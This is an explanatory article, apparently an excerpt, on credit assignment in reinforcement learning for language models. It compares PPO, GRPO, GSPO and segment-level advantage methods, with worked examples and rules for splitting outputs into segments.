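# Splitting Language Model Outputs into Steps for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning

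## How one reward is spread over a long output

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, something scores the result, and the training procedure changes the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. AI developers apply it to language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, largely to improve them at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a computer can check. In much of this training, a single score arrives after the last token and gives little information about which tokens, lines or tool calls contributed to it. This is usually called the credit assignment problem, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes it as a bottleneck for the whole field.

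One family of remedies splits the output into segments (contiguous runs of tokens) and computes credit for each segment separately. These methods have to improve on the way standard algorithms already spread one score over a long text.

### A school problem in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose a model is given this problem: a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 50 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 2, so how many bags are there? The correct answer is 11. The model writes "6 × 12 = 72", then "72 − 50 = 32", then "32 ÷ 2 = 16", then "Answer: 16". The second line is wrong (it should give 22), but the other lines are correct given what precedes them.

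The *policy* is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *state* is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far. The *action* is the next token. The *reward* is the number that scores the work. Here it is an *outcome reward*, a single score for the whole output. The score is 1 if the final answer is 11 and 0 otherwise, so this output gets 0.

The *value* of a state is the expected outcome reward if the current model continues from there. If the reward is 0 or 1, the value is the chance of ending on the right answer. Suppose the model solves this problem three times in four. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern real ones would.

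| Text so far | Value | Change made by the last line |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.75 | |
| … 6 × 12 = 72 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| … 72 − 50 = 32 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| … 32 ÷ 2 = 16 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| … Answer: 16 | 0 | −0.05 |

The value after the slip is slightly above zero because the model sometimes repairs a mistake. Each further line that builds on the wrong number makes a repair less likely.

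The *advantage* of an action measures how much better it is than the model's average behaviour in the same state. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines it as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V$ is the value and $Q$ is the expected reward after the model takes action $a$. When a model writes a solution by itself and gets no reward before the end, a token's advantage is the value after the token minus the value before it. The token "32" accounts for nearly all of the −0.70 above.

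### The policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning of language models rests on one formula, the policy gradient. In the notation of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, it reads

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability the model gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and $\hat A_t$ for an estimate of that token's advantage. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely, and the advantage multiplies it. A positive advantage makes the token more likely after the same text, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude produces a larger update.

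Suppose that after "72 − 50 =" the model gives "22" a probability of 0.85 and "32" a probability of 0.10. An update with a negative advantage on "32" lowers its probability, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, the other tokens together gain what "32" loses. The advantage multiplies the update, so it determines whether a token's probability is pushed up or down and how strongly. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms most relevant here, differ mainly in how they compute the advantage.

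### PPO and its critic

PPO, proximal policy optimization, limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the text. PPO maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

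With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 0.10 brings no further gain past 0.12. The 2017 paper reports an average normalized score of 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks with this clipping, and −0.39 without any limit.

The advantages usually come from a *critic*, a second network that predicts value from the text so far. Training fits the critic by shrinking the squared gap between its predictions and the rewards that actually arrive. PPO then turns the predictions into one advantage per token with a formula from the 2015 paper, generalized advantage estimation:

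$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The quantity $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's forecast across one token, plus any reward $r_t$ received there. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks distant rewards, but here $\gamma = 1$. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the later $\delta$ values each token is credited with.

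At $\lambda = 0$ a token gets only its own jump. With a perfect critic, the "32" in the baker's problem gets about −0.70 and the first line keeps its small positive credit. However, any error in the critic directly affects the update. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum equals the final reward minus the forecast at that point, which is right on average however bad the critic is, but much noisier. Credit is also less precise, because the tokens of the correct first line now get between −0.75 and −0.80, about as much blame as the slip itself, while the tokens after the slip get a penalty of only 0.10 or less.

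So credit can still be spread widely across an output even with a critic. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$ for an output of $l$ tokens. With this setting, a drop in the critic's forecast at the end of an output still counts against the first token at about half strength. Their method was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so critics are still in use. The section on estimating value by sampling covers how accurate they are.

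### GRPO and its group

A critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), points out that it is typically another model of about the same size as the one in training, and that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to fit a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO drops the critic. For each problem it samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them all, and gives every token $t$ of output $i$ the same advantage:

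$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

This number then goes into the same clipped objective as in PPO:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\right), \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

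where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$, $S_i$ is the average of the clipped term over those tokens, and the last term of $J$ is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The original experiments sampled 64 outputs per question, none longer than 1,024 tokens.

The group average replaces the critic's forecast, but only for the starting state. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, as a result, the advantage is one number per output when the reward comes only at the end and there is no discount. GRPO can therefore distinguish good outputs from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within an output. It is still used on very large models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, describe training Alibaba's flagship Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, with group-relative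 advantages and no critic.

### One wrong line

If GRPO samples a group of eight outputs for the baker's problem and six are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of a correct output then gets an advantage of +0.58, and every token of a failed one gets −1.73. In the output with the subtraction error, the correct step "6 × 12 = 72" gets the same −1.73 as the faulty step "72 − 50 = 32", so the update makes both less likely. *TACO* (2026) describes the same effect in models that call tools such as a code interpreter, where a correct early call is penalized whenever a later call makes the answer wrong.

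*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits this multiplier into the token's own contribution and the sum of the other tokens' contributions, which is noise for that token. The table of values allows the same split by line. The output as a whole fell 0.75 short of expectation (dividing −0.75 by 0.433 gives GRPO's −1.73). The first line contributed +0.05 and the lines after it contributed −0.80, so for the first line the noise is sixteen times as large as the signal and has the opposite sign.

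If all eight outputs open with "6 × 12 = 72" and have the same length, the six pushes of +0.58 and two of −1.73 cancel, leaving the line unaffected. Uniform credit is less reliable for good lines that few outputs share. Suppose only one output in the group checks its multiplication, and that output then gets the subtraction wrong. The check receives the full −1.73, and nothing in the group offsets it. Over enough groups, the average credit for checking would be right, because outputs that include the check would succeed more often than the rest. Schulman and colleagues explain in the 2015 paper that scoring every action by the total reward gives an unbiased gradient, but the noise grows with the number of actions because the effect of each one mixes with the effects of all the others. The problem with uniform credit is mostly that training needs more samples.

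More samples of the same kind do not always help. When all outputs in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted such groups in the first round of training a small model. They found 9 of 16 in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and 14 of 16 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Some of those failed attempts surely contained useful moves, which received no credit.

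Marvin Minsky asked the underlying question in 1961, in a passage quoted by Fan and colleagues: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" For language models, some evidence suggests that only a small minority of decisions matter. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a base model wrote solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, while a version trained by reinforcement learning replaced about 4% of the tokens. Together, the two models solved 19 problems that the base model alone had failed in all 16 attempts. However, 4% came to around 250 tokens per solution, and the most common insertions included "the" and "we", so this does not prove that one or two tokens decide an answer.

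### How long the outputs are

The baker's solution is a few dozen tokens long. Zhang estimates that a typical output is about 500 tokens for problems at the level of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. He considers uniform credit crude but workable for shorter outputs.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that five leading models of that year used 13,000 to 24,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 18,000 to 45,000 on a set of olympiad-level questions. Newer models do not all produce longer outputs. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 3,235 tokens on mathematics for GPT-5.4 at medium effort and 111,211 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort, with accuracies of 78% and 77%. They chose problems on which lengths vary most, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary problems.

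Agents, models that act in an environment by calling tools and reading the replies, produce the longest records. The runs in *Interlock* (2026) average about 84,000 tokens, 28 turns (a turn is everything the agent writes between two replies) and 42 tool calls. Wang and colleagues report 700,000 or more tokens per run. Many such totals overstate how much text a run contains, because they count the same text again each time the model rereads it. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, the model writes roughly 0.5% of all tokens, and only that text needs credit. Even so, credit for one outcome has to be divided among dozens or hundreds of separate decisions.

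### Three ways to use the score

Most of the experiments in this field come down to a comparison among three options.

The first is *outcome reward only*, where the output gets one score at the end and the algorithm applies it to the whole output. Standard GRPO is the usual example, and in the baker's problem it gives all four lines −1.73.

The second is *outcome reward divided among segments*. The score still comes only from the final answer, but each segment gets credit according to how much it changed the expected outcome, as in the right-hand column of the table above. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, estimates that change by sampling new completions from the boundaries before and after a segment and comparing how often they succeed.

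The third is *process supervision*, in which a person, a trained model or a prompted model judges the intermediate steps. A judge of the baker's solution might mark the first line correct and the second wrong, and would have to decide how to grade "32 ÷ 2 = 16", a correct division of a wrong number. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a process reward model, trained to score steps, grades each one. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized grades for its own step and all later ones.

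## Treating segments as actions in a decision process

The table of values for the baker's problem had one row per line of the solution, but the model wrote the solution one token at a time. Treating a line as a single action needs some justification, which comes from a theory older than language models.

### From tokens to segments

A Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, a reward and a discount $\gamma$. The word "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of whatever comes next, so the route to that state no longer matters. Text generation fits this description easily. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) sets out the usual token-level version, for a prompt $x$ and tokens $a_0, a_1, \dots$:

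$$s_t = (x, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

Each transition appends the chosen token to the text. The state and the token together determine the next state, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. The process stops after a limited number of tokens, and the discount factor is often 1.

To get the segment-level process, cut the output into contiguous segments $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and keep only the states at the boundaries:

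$$b_0 = x, \qquad b_k = (x, z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

The state is now the prompt plus the earlier segments, the action is the next segment, and the transition appends it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, use this definition, with a single reward for the correctness of the final answer. The probability of a segment is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

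$$\pi_\theta(z_k \mid b_{k-1}) = \prod_{t \in z_k} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

At least in the methods discussed here, treating segments as actions changes only where the training procedure measures value and how many tokens share one amount of credit. The model still chooses one token at a time. It has no outputs for whole segments, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible segments of 20 tokens.

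### Actions of different lengths

In an ordinary Markov decision process, every action takes one time step. A segment may be three tokens long or three hundred, so treating segments as actions gives a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can have different durations. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) explains how the two kinds of process are related.

Their central concept is the *option*, a course of action defined by a policy for choosing the small actions, a condition for stopping, and a set of states in which it may start. An option for opening a door would consist of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. It would stop once the door is open and be available only where there is a door. A single small action counts as an option that lasts one step. Sutton and colleagues proved that if an agent in a Markov decision process chooses only among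 a fixed set of options, and runs each one until it stops, its choices form a semi-Markov decision process. This is because the next state, the reward and the duration depend only on the option and the state in which it began. In earlier work they had called similar structures "macro-actions", and papers on language models use both names.

"Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs" gives the example of an agent in a grid of four connected rooms. When planning used single moves, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. When it used options for walking to a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. Segments similarly reduce the number of decisions between the prompt and the reward. If each segment has 100 tokens, a reward at the end of 5,000 tokens is only 50 decisions away. An agent limited to doorway options could never reach a goal in the middle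 of a room, but segments don't create this problem because the language model can still write any token.

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied options to text. In its version, every segment follows the same policy, the language model, and may start anywhere, so only the stopping condition has to be designed. The next section covers the paper's experiments with stopping conditions.

Duration enters the mathematics through the discount. If segment $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and brings in a reward $r_k$, the value before it satisfies

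$$V(b_{k-1}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_k + \gamma^{n_k}\, V(b_k)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a segment of 200 tokens multiplies the value after it by 0.13, so long segments are penalized whatever they contain. With $\gamma = 1$, a segment's length does not affect the discount. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) uses $\gamma = 1$ for CARL, its method for training models to use tools, in which an output has at most 15 segments. Gao and colleagues write their equations with one factor of $\gamma$ per segment instead of one per token, which is equivalent when $\gamma = 1$.

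### What a segment earns

As with tokens, the advantage of a segment is $Q - V$. Once the model has written segment $z_k$ the next state is certain, so $Q(b_{k-1}, z_k) = r_k + \gamma^{n_k} V(b_k)$. Now set $\gamma = 1$ and let the only reward be $R$, at the end. For every segment but the last, the segment advantage is

$$A_k = V(b_k) - V(b_{k-1})$$

and for the last it is $A_K = R - V(b_{K-1})$, because nothing remains to be earned after the end and the reward itself takes the place of a value. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, adopt the difference in values as their definition, while Kumar and colleagues derive both formulas from the semi-Markov equation above.

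Adding up the advantages of a whole output gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k = \left[V(b_1) - V(b_0)\right] + \left[V(b_2) - V(b_1)\right] + \dots + \left[R - V(b_{K-1})\right] = R - V(b_0)$$

Every intermediate value occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the reward and the starting value survive.

Suppose a model solves a geometry problem in 40% of its attempts. In one attempt, it lists the given facts, draws a helpful extra line, misreads an angle, and calculates a wrong answer from it. Using invented values at the boundaries between these steps, we can calculate the credit for each step as follows.

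| Segment | Value before | Value after | Segment advantage | Outcome-only credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the given facts | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Draws a helpful line | 0.45 | 0.85 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Misreads an angle | 0.85 | 0.20 | −0.65 | −0.40 |
| Calculates the answer | 0.20 | 0 (the reward) | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The four segment advantages sum to −0.40, which is the reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.40. Segment credit thus divides the −0.40 among the segments, while an outcome-only method with the same baseline applies the full −0.40 to each one, including the segment that doubled the chance of success. Switching to segment credit therefore changes the size of the updates as well as their direction, and an experiment that keeps the learning rate fixed tests both changes at once.

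The identity holds for any set of values, accurate or not. If a critic estimates the value after the helpful line as 0.65 instead of 0.85, that line receives +0.20, the misread angle receives −0.45, and the total is still −0.40. An error at one boundary moves credit between the two adjacent segments without changing the sum, so the sum can't reveal the error.

Segment advantages resemble two older results in reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues compare their formula to potential-based shaping (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which adds a bonus of the form $\Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before})$ to the reward. This bonus leaves the best policy unchanged for any fixed function $\Phi$. A critic's values change during training, so the guarantee applies fully only once they settle. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) starts from RUDDER, an algorithm that spreads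 a delayed reward over earlier actions. Under RUDDER's ideal redistribution, the expected future reward is zero at every point. Segment advantages meet this standard if the values are exact. After the helpful line, for example, 85% of continuations succeed and receive a further +0.15, while 15% fail and receive −0.85, which averages to zero.

PPO's $\lambda$ setting also applies to segments. At $\lambda = 0$, a segment gets only its own change in value, as in the table. At $\lambda = 1$, it gets $R - V(b_{k-1})$, so the four segments get −0.40, −0.45, −0.85 and −0.20, and the helpful line is penalized again. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the reward is 0 or 1 and the values lie in between, $\lambda = 1$ can never give two segments of one output opposite signs. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks was 48.0 at $\lambda = 0$, 48.1 at 0.1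 and 40.9 at 1. They chose 0, which makes the result depend heavily on an accurate critic.

### From credit to an update

Training still adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, so a segment's credit has to be assigned to its tokens. The simplest way is to copy $A_k$ to every token in the segment and leave the rest of PPO unchanged, with a separate probability ratio $\rho_t$ for each token. Kumar and colleagues do this, and Guo and colleagues offer it as one option.

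Copying $A_k$ to every token in a segment has the same flaw as GRPO on a smaller scale, since correct tokens are penalized for an error elsewhere in their segment. But this noise affects only tokens in that segment, and it cancels on average. For a token in the middle, $A_k$ is the sum of the changes in value before, at and after that token. The change before it was already fixed when the model chose the token, so it doesn't bias the update toward any choice. The change after it averages to zero, because a value is by definition the average reward over everything the model might write next.

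This argument holds only if the values are exact and the cutting rule uses only the text up to the cut. Gao and colleagues break the second condition. They cut at the tokens with the highest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its next token, ranked over the whole output, so the position of an early boundary depends on later text. Strictly speaking, such segments are not options either, since an option's stopping condition may use only what has happened so far. The resulting bias is probably small.

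Guo and colleagues also tried giving a segment's credit only to tokens the model had considered unlikely, on the theory that near-certain tokens contribute little to a change in value. On GSM8K with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 45.7%, segment credit copied to all tokens reached 55.0%, and segment credit with this filter reached 56.7%. Adding the filter alone to ordinary GRPO reached 53.6%, so much of the gain from segment credit in that experiment was also available from a change that takes less compute and uses no segments.

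The alternative to copying is to treat the segment as one action throughout and give it one probability ratio, the product of its token ratios:

$$\rho_{z_k} = \frac{\pi_\theta(z_k \mid b_{k-1})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(z_k \mid b_{k-1})} = \prod_{t \in z_k} \rho_t$$

PPO's clipped objective then has one term per segment, $\min\left(\rho_{z_k} A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{z_k}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_k\right)$. Chai and colleagues write their objective this way, but the code in their appendix clips each token's ratio separately, which in effect copies the segment's advantage to each of its tokens.

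In the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1, and the two approaches push each token in the same direction, though they may weight long and short segments differently. Other differences arise only when training reuses the same outputs for further updates and the model's weights move away from those that generated the text.

### How clipping behaves

When each token has its own ratio and $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive credit stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, while neighbouring tokens can still contribute. Using one ratio for the whole segment makes all its tokens stop contributing at the same time.

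With the plain product, whether a segment keeps contributing depends strongly on its length. Suppose an update has made every token 1% more likely. A segment of 10 tokens then has a ratio of 1.10 and keeps contributing, while a segment of 50 tokens has a ratio of 1.64 and stops contributing. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) gives the general bound. If the logarithm of each token ratio lies between $-L$ and $L$, the product over $T$ tokens can lie anywhere from $e^{-LT}$ to $e^{LT}$.

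The common remedy is to take the $T$-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios and stays between $e^{-L}$ and $e^{L}$ at any length. Gao and colleagues do this, as does *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026). The mean is no longer the true probability ratio of the segment, and Gao and colleagues accept the resulting bias to make updates more stable. The mean can also hide a large change in a single token. In a 20-token segment with $\epsilon = 0.2$, one initially rare token could become 38 times as likely before clipping took effect, if the probabilities of the other 19 did not change.

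A geometric mean therefore needs a much narrower clipping range. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced GSPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a variant of GRPO that uses one such mean for the whole output. They clipped it at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the token ratios in their GRPO baseline. The upper limit still allows the probability of a 500-token output to grow by a factor of 1.22, and that of a 5,000-token output by a factor of 7.4. GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, but it learned faster in their runs with a 30-billion-parameter model.

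Zheng and colleagues explain this by the ratio's purpose, which is to correct for the text having been written by an older version of the model. Such a correction works only on average over many samples. A token ratio uses only one sampled token, so they argue that it mainly adds noise. The noise was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. In one such model, about 10% of the subnetworks active for the same text changed after every update. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) adds that if all tokens share one advantage, the ratio weights each token in a way unrelated to credit. The same applies when every token in a segment receives the segment's credit. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward, which implies using one ratio per segment when credit is assigned by segment.

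There is little evidence that the ratio itself matters. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment with a variant of GSPO that keeps the clipping but doesn't weight the update by the ratio. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlap, so the effect probably comes from which text clipping removes from the update. Lai-Dang and Shin found gains from segment ratios in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 8.33%, against 4.58% with GRPO, or about 20 correct answers in 240 attempts instead of 11. But their method divides the GRPO advantage of the whole output among segments according to their entropy, without estimating values at segment boundaries, so the advantages of all segments in an output have the same sign. The model's outputs also grew longer during training, so the gain could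 have several causes.

### From one token to the whole output

Setting segment length to either extreme gives a familiar algorithm. If every segment is one token long, the segment advantage is the change in value across that token, which is PPO's advantage at $\lambda = 0$, and the segment ratio is the ordinary token ratio.

If one segment covers the whole output, its advantage is $R - V(x)$. Each prompt then involves only one decision, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. Replacing $V(x)$ with the average reward of a group gives GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. Using this advantage with token ratios gives GRPO, and using it with the geometric mean of those ratios gives GSPO. Chai and colleagues and Ielanskyi and colleagues both describe these two extremes. Between them, longer segments mean fewer values to estimate but more tokens sharing the same advantage.

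### What the definition assumes

The text so far has to be a complete state. This is true when a model solves a mathematics problem without tools, because the network computes its next-token probabilities only from that text. An agent's chance of success may also depend on files or program variables that the text does not show, a problem covered in the later section on resource-intensive resampling. Tools also make the transition random. If a sensible search query returns a useless page, the value drops, and the segment containing the query is assigned the drop. This effect averages out over many replies, but a single measurement reflects both the quality of the query and luck.

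Methods that estimate value by sampling continuations must also be able to restart generation from a boundary. This is easy with plain text, because the training program can feed the same opening to the model repeatedly. The opening need not end at a meaningful point, and Guo and colleagues allow cuts anywhere. A critic doesn't require a restart, because it estimates value from just the text up to the boundary.

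Finally, value depends on the current model, so the same reasonable action can deserve credit with one model and none with another. Kumar and colleagues gave one question to two versions of a model and recorded their critics' value estimates. The estimate for the version with 3 billion parameters started at 0.32 and rose after a search. The estimate for the version with 7 billion started at 0.71 and did not rise after a search, because that model could already answer the question.

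A correct step can earn negative credit. Suppose the model in the geometry problem, at a value of 0.85, switches from a short argument to a valid but long calculation in which it often makes mistakes, and the value falls to 0.60. The calculation gets a credit of −0.25 even if every line is correct. This penalty is appropriate for the current model, since the short argument works more often, but it may also steer the model away from a method it could have mastered with practice.

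## Choosing where to cut

The formulas for segment advantages hold for any set of boundaries, so the designer has to choose one. If the values come from sampled continuations, each extra boundary adds a lot of computation, because the model has to write the rest of the solution several more times. Ideally, the boundaries would sit just before and after each large change in value, but finding those places requires the same sampling. In practice, cutting rules use information that takes less computation to obtain, such as the layout of the text, its length, or the model's uncertainty while writing it.

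### Layout, length and grammar

Line breaks are easy to detect, and in short mathematical solutions a line usually holds one calculation. In longer reasoning, one thought often takes several lines, so many methods cut at blank lines, which separate paragraphs. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) justifies this choice mainly by precedent. People who graded solutions for PRM800K, a large dataset of step-by-step judgements, worked with steps separated by newlines, and their grades suggest that these breaks often match the subgoals a reader would see. The paper acknowledges that there are few direct tests of cutting rules.

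Keyword rules cut at words such as "Wait" or "Therefore", which reasoning models often use to start a new thought. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) uses a keyword list by default because matching is fast, but a list works only for the languages it covers. Ielanskyi and colleagues object that keywords reflect a human idea of where thoughts begin, which may not suit the algorithm.

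An even simpler method is to start a new segment every $n$ tokens, even if that splits a number in two. This makes the compute needed easy to predict. Chai and colleagues also tried random segment lengths. They shuffled a list containing three copies each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 10, used it to divide the first 60 tokens, and put any remaining tokens into one last segment.

Chai and colleagues' grammatical rule needs a parser, a program that divides a sentence into clauses, phrases and words. They divide the whole text into smaller and smaller grammatical units until a unit has fewer than five tokens, and make that unit a segment. A lone token, such as a punctuation mark, joins the segment before it. Every output has to go through the parser, and program code needs a separate one. The parser's tokens may also differ from the language model's, and where they did, Chai and colleagues went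 back to ordinary PPO.

The model can also mark the steps itself. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to write its solution as a series of thoughts, each ending in a pattern that the training program can detect. This requires a longer prompt and a few extra tokens, and it works only if the model follows the format.

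### Uncertainty

If the model was almost certain to write a particular token, that token can't have changed the value much. Suppose the model gives a token the probability $p$. The value before the token is an average over everything the model might write next, so

$$V_{\text{before}} = p\,V_{\text{after}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{other}}$$

where $V_{\text{other}}$ is the average value after the alternatives. Rearranging gives

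$$V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}} = (1-p)\,(V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{other}})$$

With rewards of 0 or 1, a token with probability $p$ can raise or lower the value by at most $1-p$. A token with a probability of 0.95 changes it by at most 0.05, while the "32" in the baker's problem, with a probability of 0.10, could change it by up to 0.90.

Guo and colleagues build their cutting rule on this idea. Their method, Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), marks every token whose probability was below a threshold $\rho$, which they set at 0.9. They call these tokens cut-points, although not every one becomes a boundary. For a given number of segments $K$, the rule chooses the boundaries that minimize

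$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k^2$$

where $m_k$ is the number of cut-points in segment $k$. Squaring penalizes crowding. Twelve cut-points in three segments cost 48 if each segment has four, and 102 if one has ten and the others have one each. The best solution spreads them evenly, so in practice the program starts a new segment after every fixed number of cut-points, such as five. The model has already computed the probabilities in order to write the text, so the rule is almost free.

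Chai and colleagues proposed an earlier, related rule based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is per token, on average. A segment continues as long as each new token lowers the perplexity and ends when a token raises it. The probabilities come from the reference copy of the model, which PPO already runs to penalize drift.

Other methods use entropy, which depends on the whole distribution over next tokens instead of the one token the model happened to write:

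$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so it takes slightly more computation. Gao and colleagues cut at the tokens with the highest entropy in each output. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) and *SHAPE* (2026) keep SPO's even spreading but mark tokens with high entropy instead of low probability.

The two measures can disagree. After "72 − 50 =", the model gives "22" a probability of 0.85 and "32" a probability of 0.10, so the entropy is about 0.5 in natural logarithms. *GEAR* (2026), which also cuts by entropy, ends a segment when the entropy passes 1.5, about the entropy of an even choice among four or five tokens. That threshold would miss the subtraction error if the model wrote "32". It would make a cut where "So", "Thus", "Then", "Now" and "Next" were about equally likely, even if the same calculation followed each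 of them. Ielanskyi and colleagues call this the trap of synonyms, and low-probability cuts have the same problem. Although a large change in value requires an uncertain token, most uncertain tokens may well leave the value unchanged.

Gao and colleagues compared how often a critic's forecast jumps sharply at high-entropy tokens with how often it does so at tokens in general. The ratio of the first rate to the second was above 1 for the most uncertain tokens, and it rose with the entropy cutoff. When the language model was frozen and the critic trained for longer, the ratio also rose above 1 at lower cutoffs. Entropy therefore locates jumps better than chance, at least when the critic's forecast is used to measure them.

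*GEAR* tested whether averaging the entropy over eight tokens would give steadier boundaries than using single tokens, but averaging performed worse. Averaging flattens short spikes in entropy and delays the cut. However, the test kept the threshold at 1.5, so the segments also became longer, which alone might explain the worse result.

Some rules combine layout with the model's uncertainty. Ielanskyi and colleagues first split the text at newlines, then repeatedly merge the two neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until they reach a target number of segments, which groups neighbouring lines the model was sure about. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) uses step markers and high-entropy tokens to choose cuts, but places them only at the ends of sentences and requires a minimum distance between them.

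### Three rules on one solution

The baker's solution shows the rule's effect. It has 17 tokens if each number, each sign and the label "Answer:" counts as one token and line breaks are ignored. We assume that only three tokens had a probability below 0.9: the opening "6", the wrong "32" in the second line, and "Answer:". The values are the same as in the first section, and the value just before the wrong "32" is still 0.80. A slash marks a line break inside a segment, and each segment's advantage is in parentheses.

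| Segment | Line breaks | Every six tokens | One cut-point per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 (+0.05) | 6 × 12 = 72 / 72 (+0.05) | 6 × 12 = 72 / 72 − 50 = (+0.05) |
| 2 | 72 − 50 = 32 (−0.70) | − 50 = 32 / 32 ÷ (−0.70) | 32 / 32 ÷ 2 = 16 (−0.75) |
| 3 | 32 ÷ 2 = 16 (−0.05) | 2 = 16 / Answer: 16 (−0.10) | Answer: 16 (−0.05) |
| 4 | Answer: 16 (−0.05) | | |

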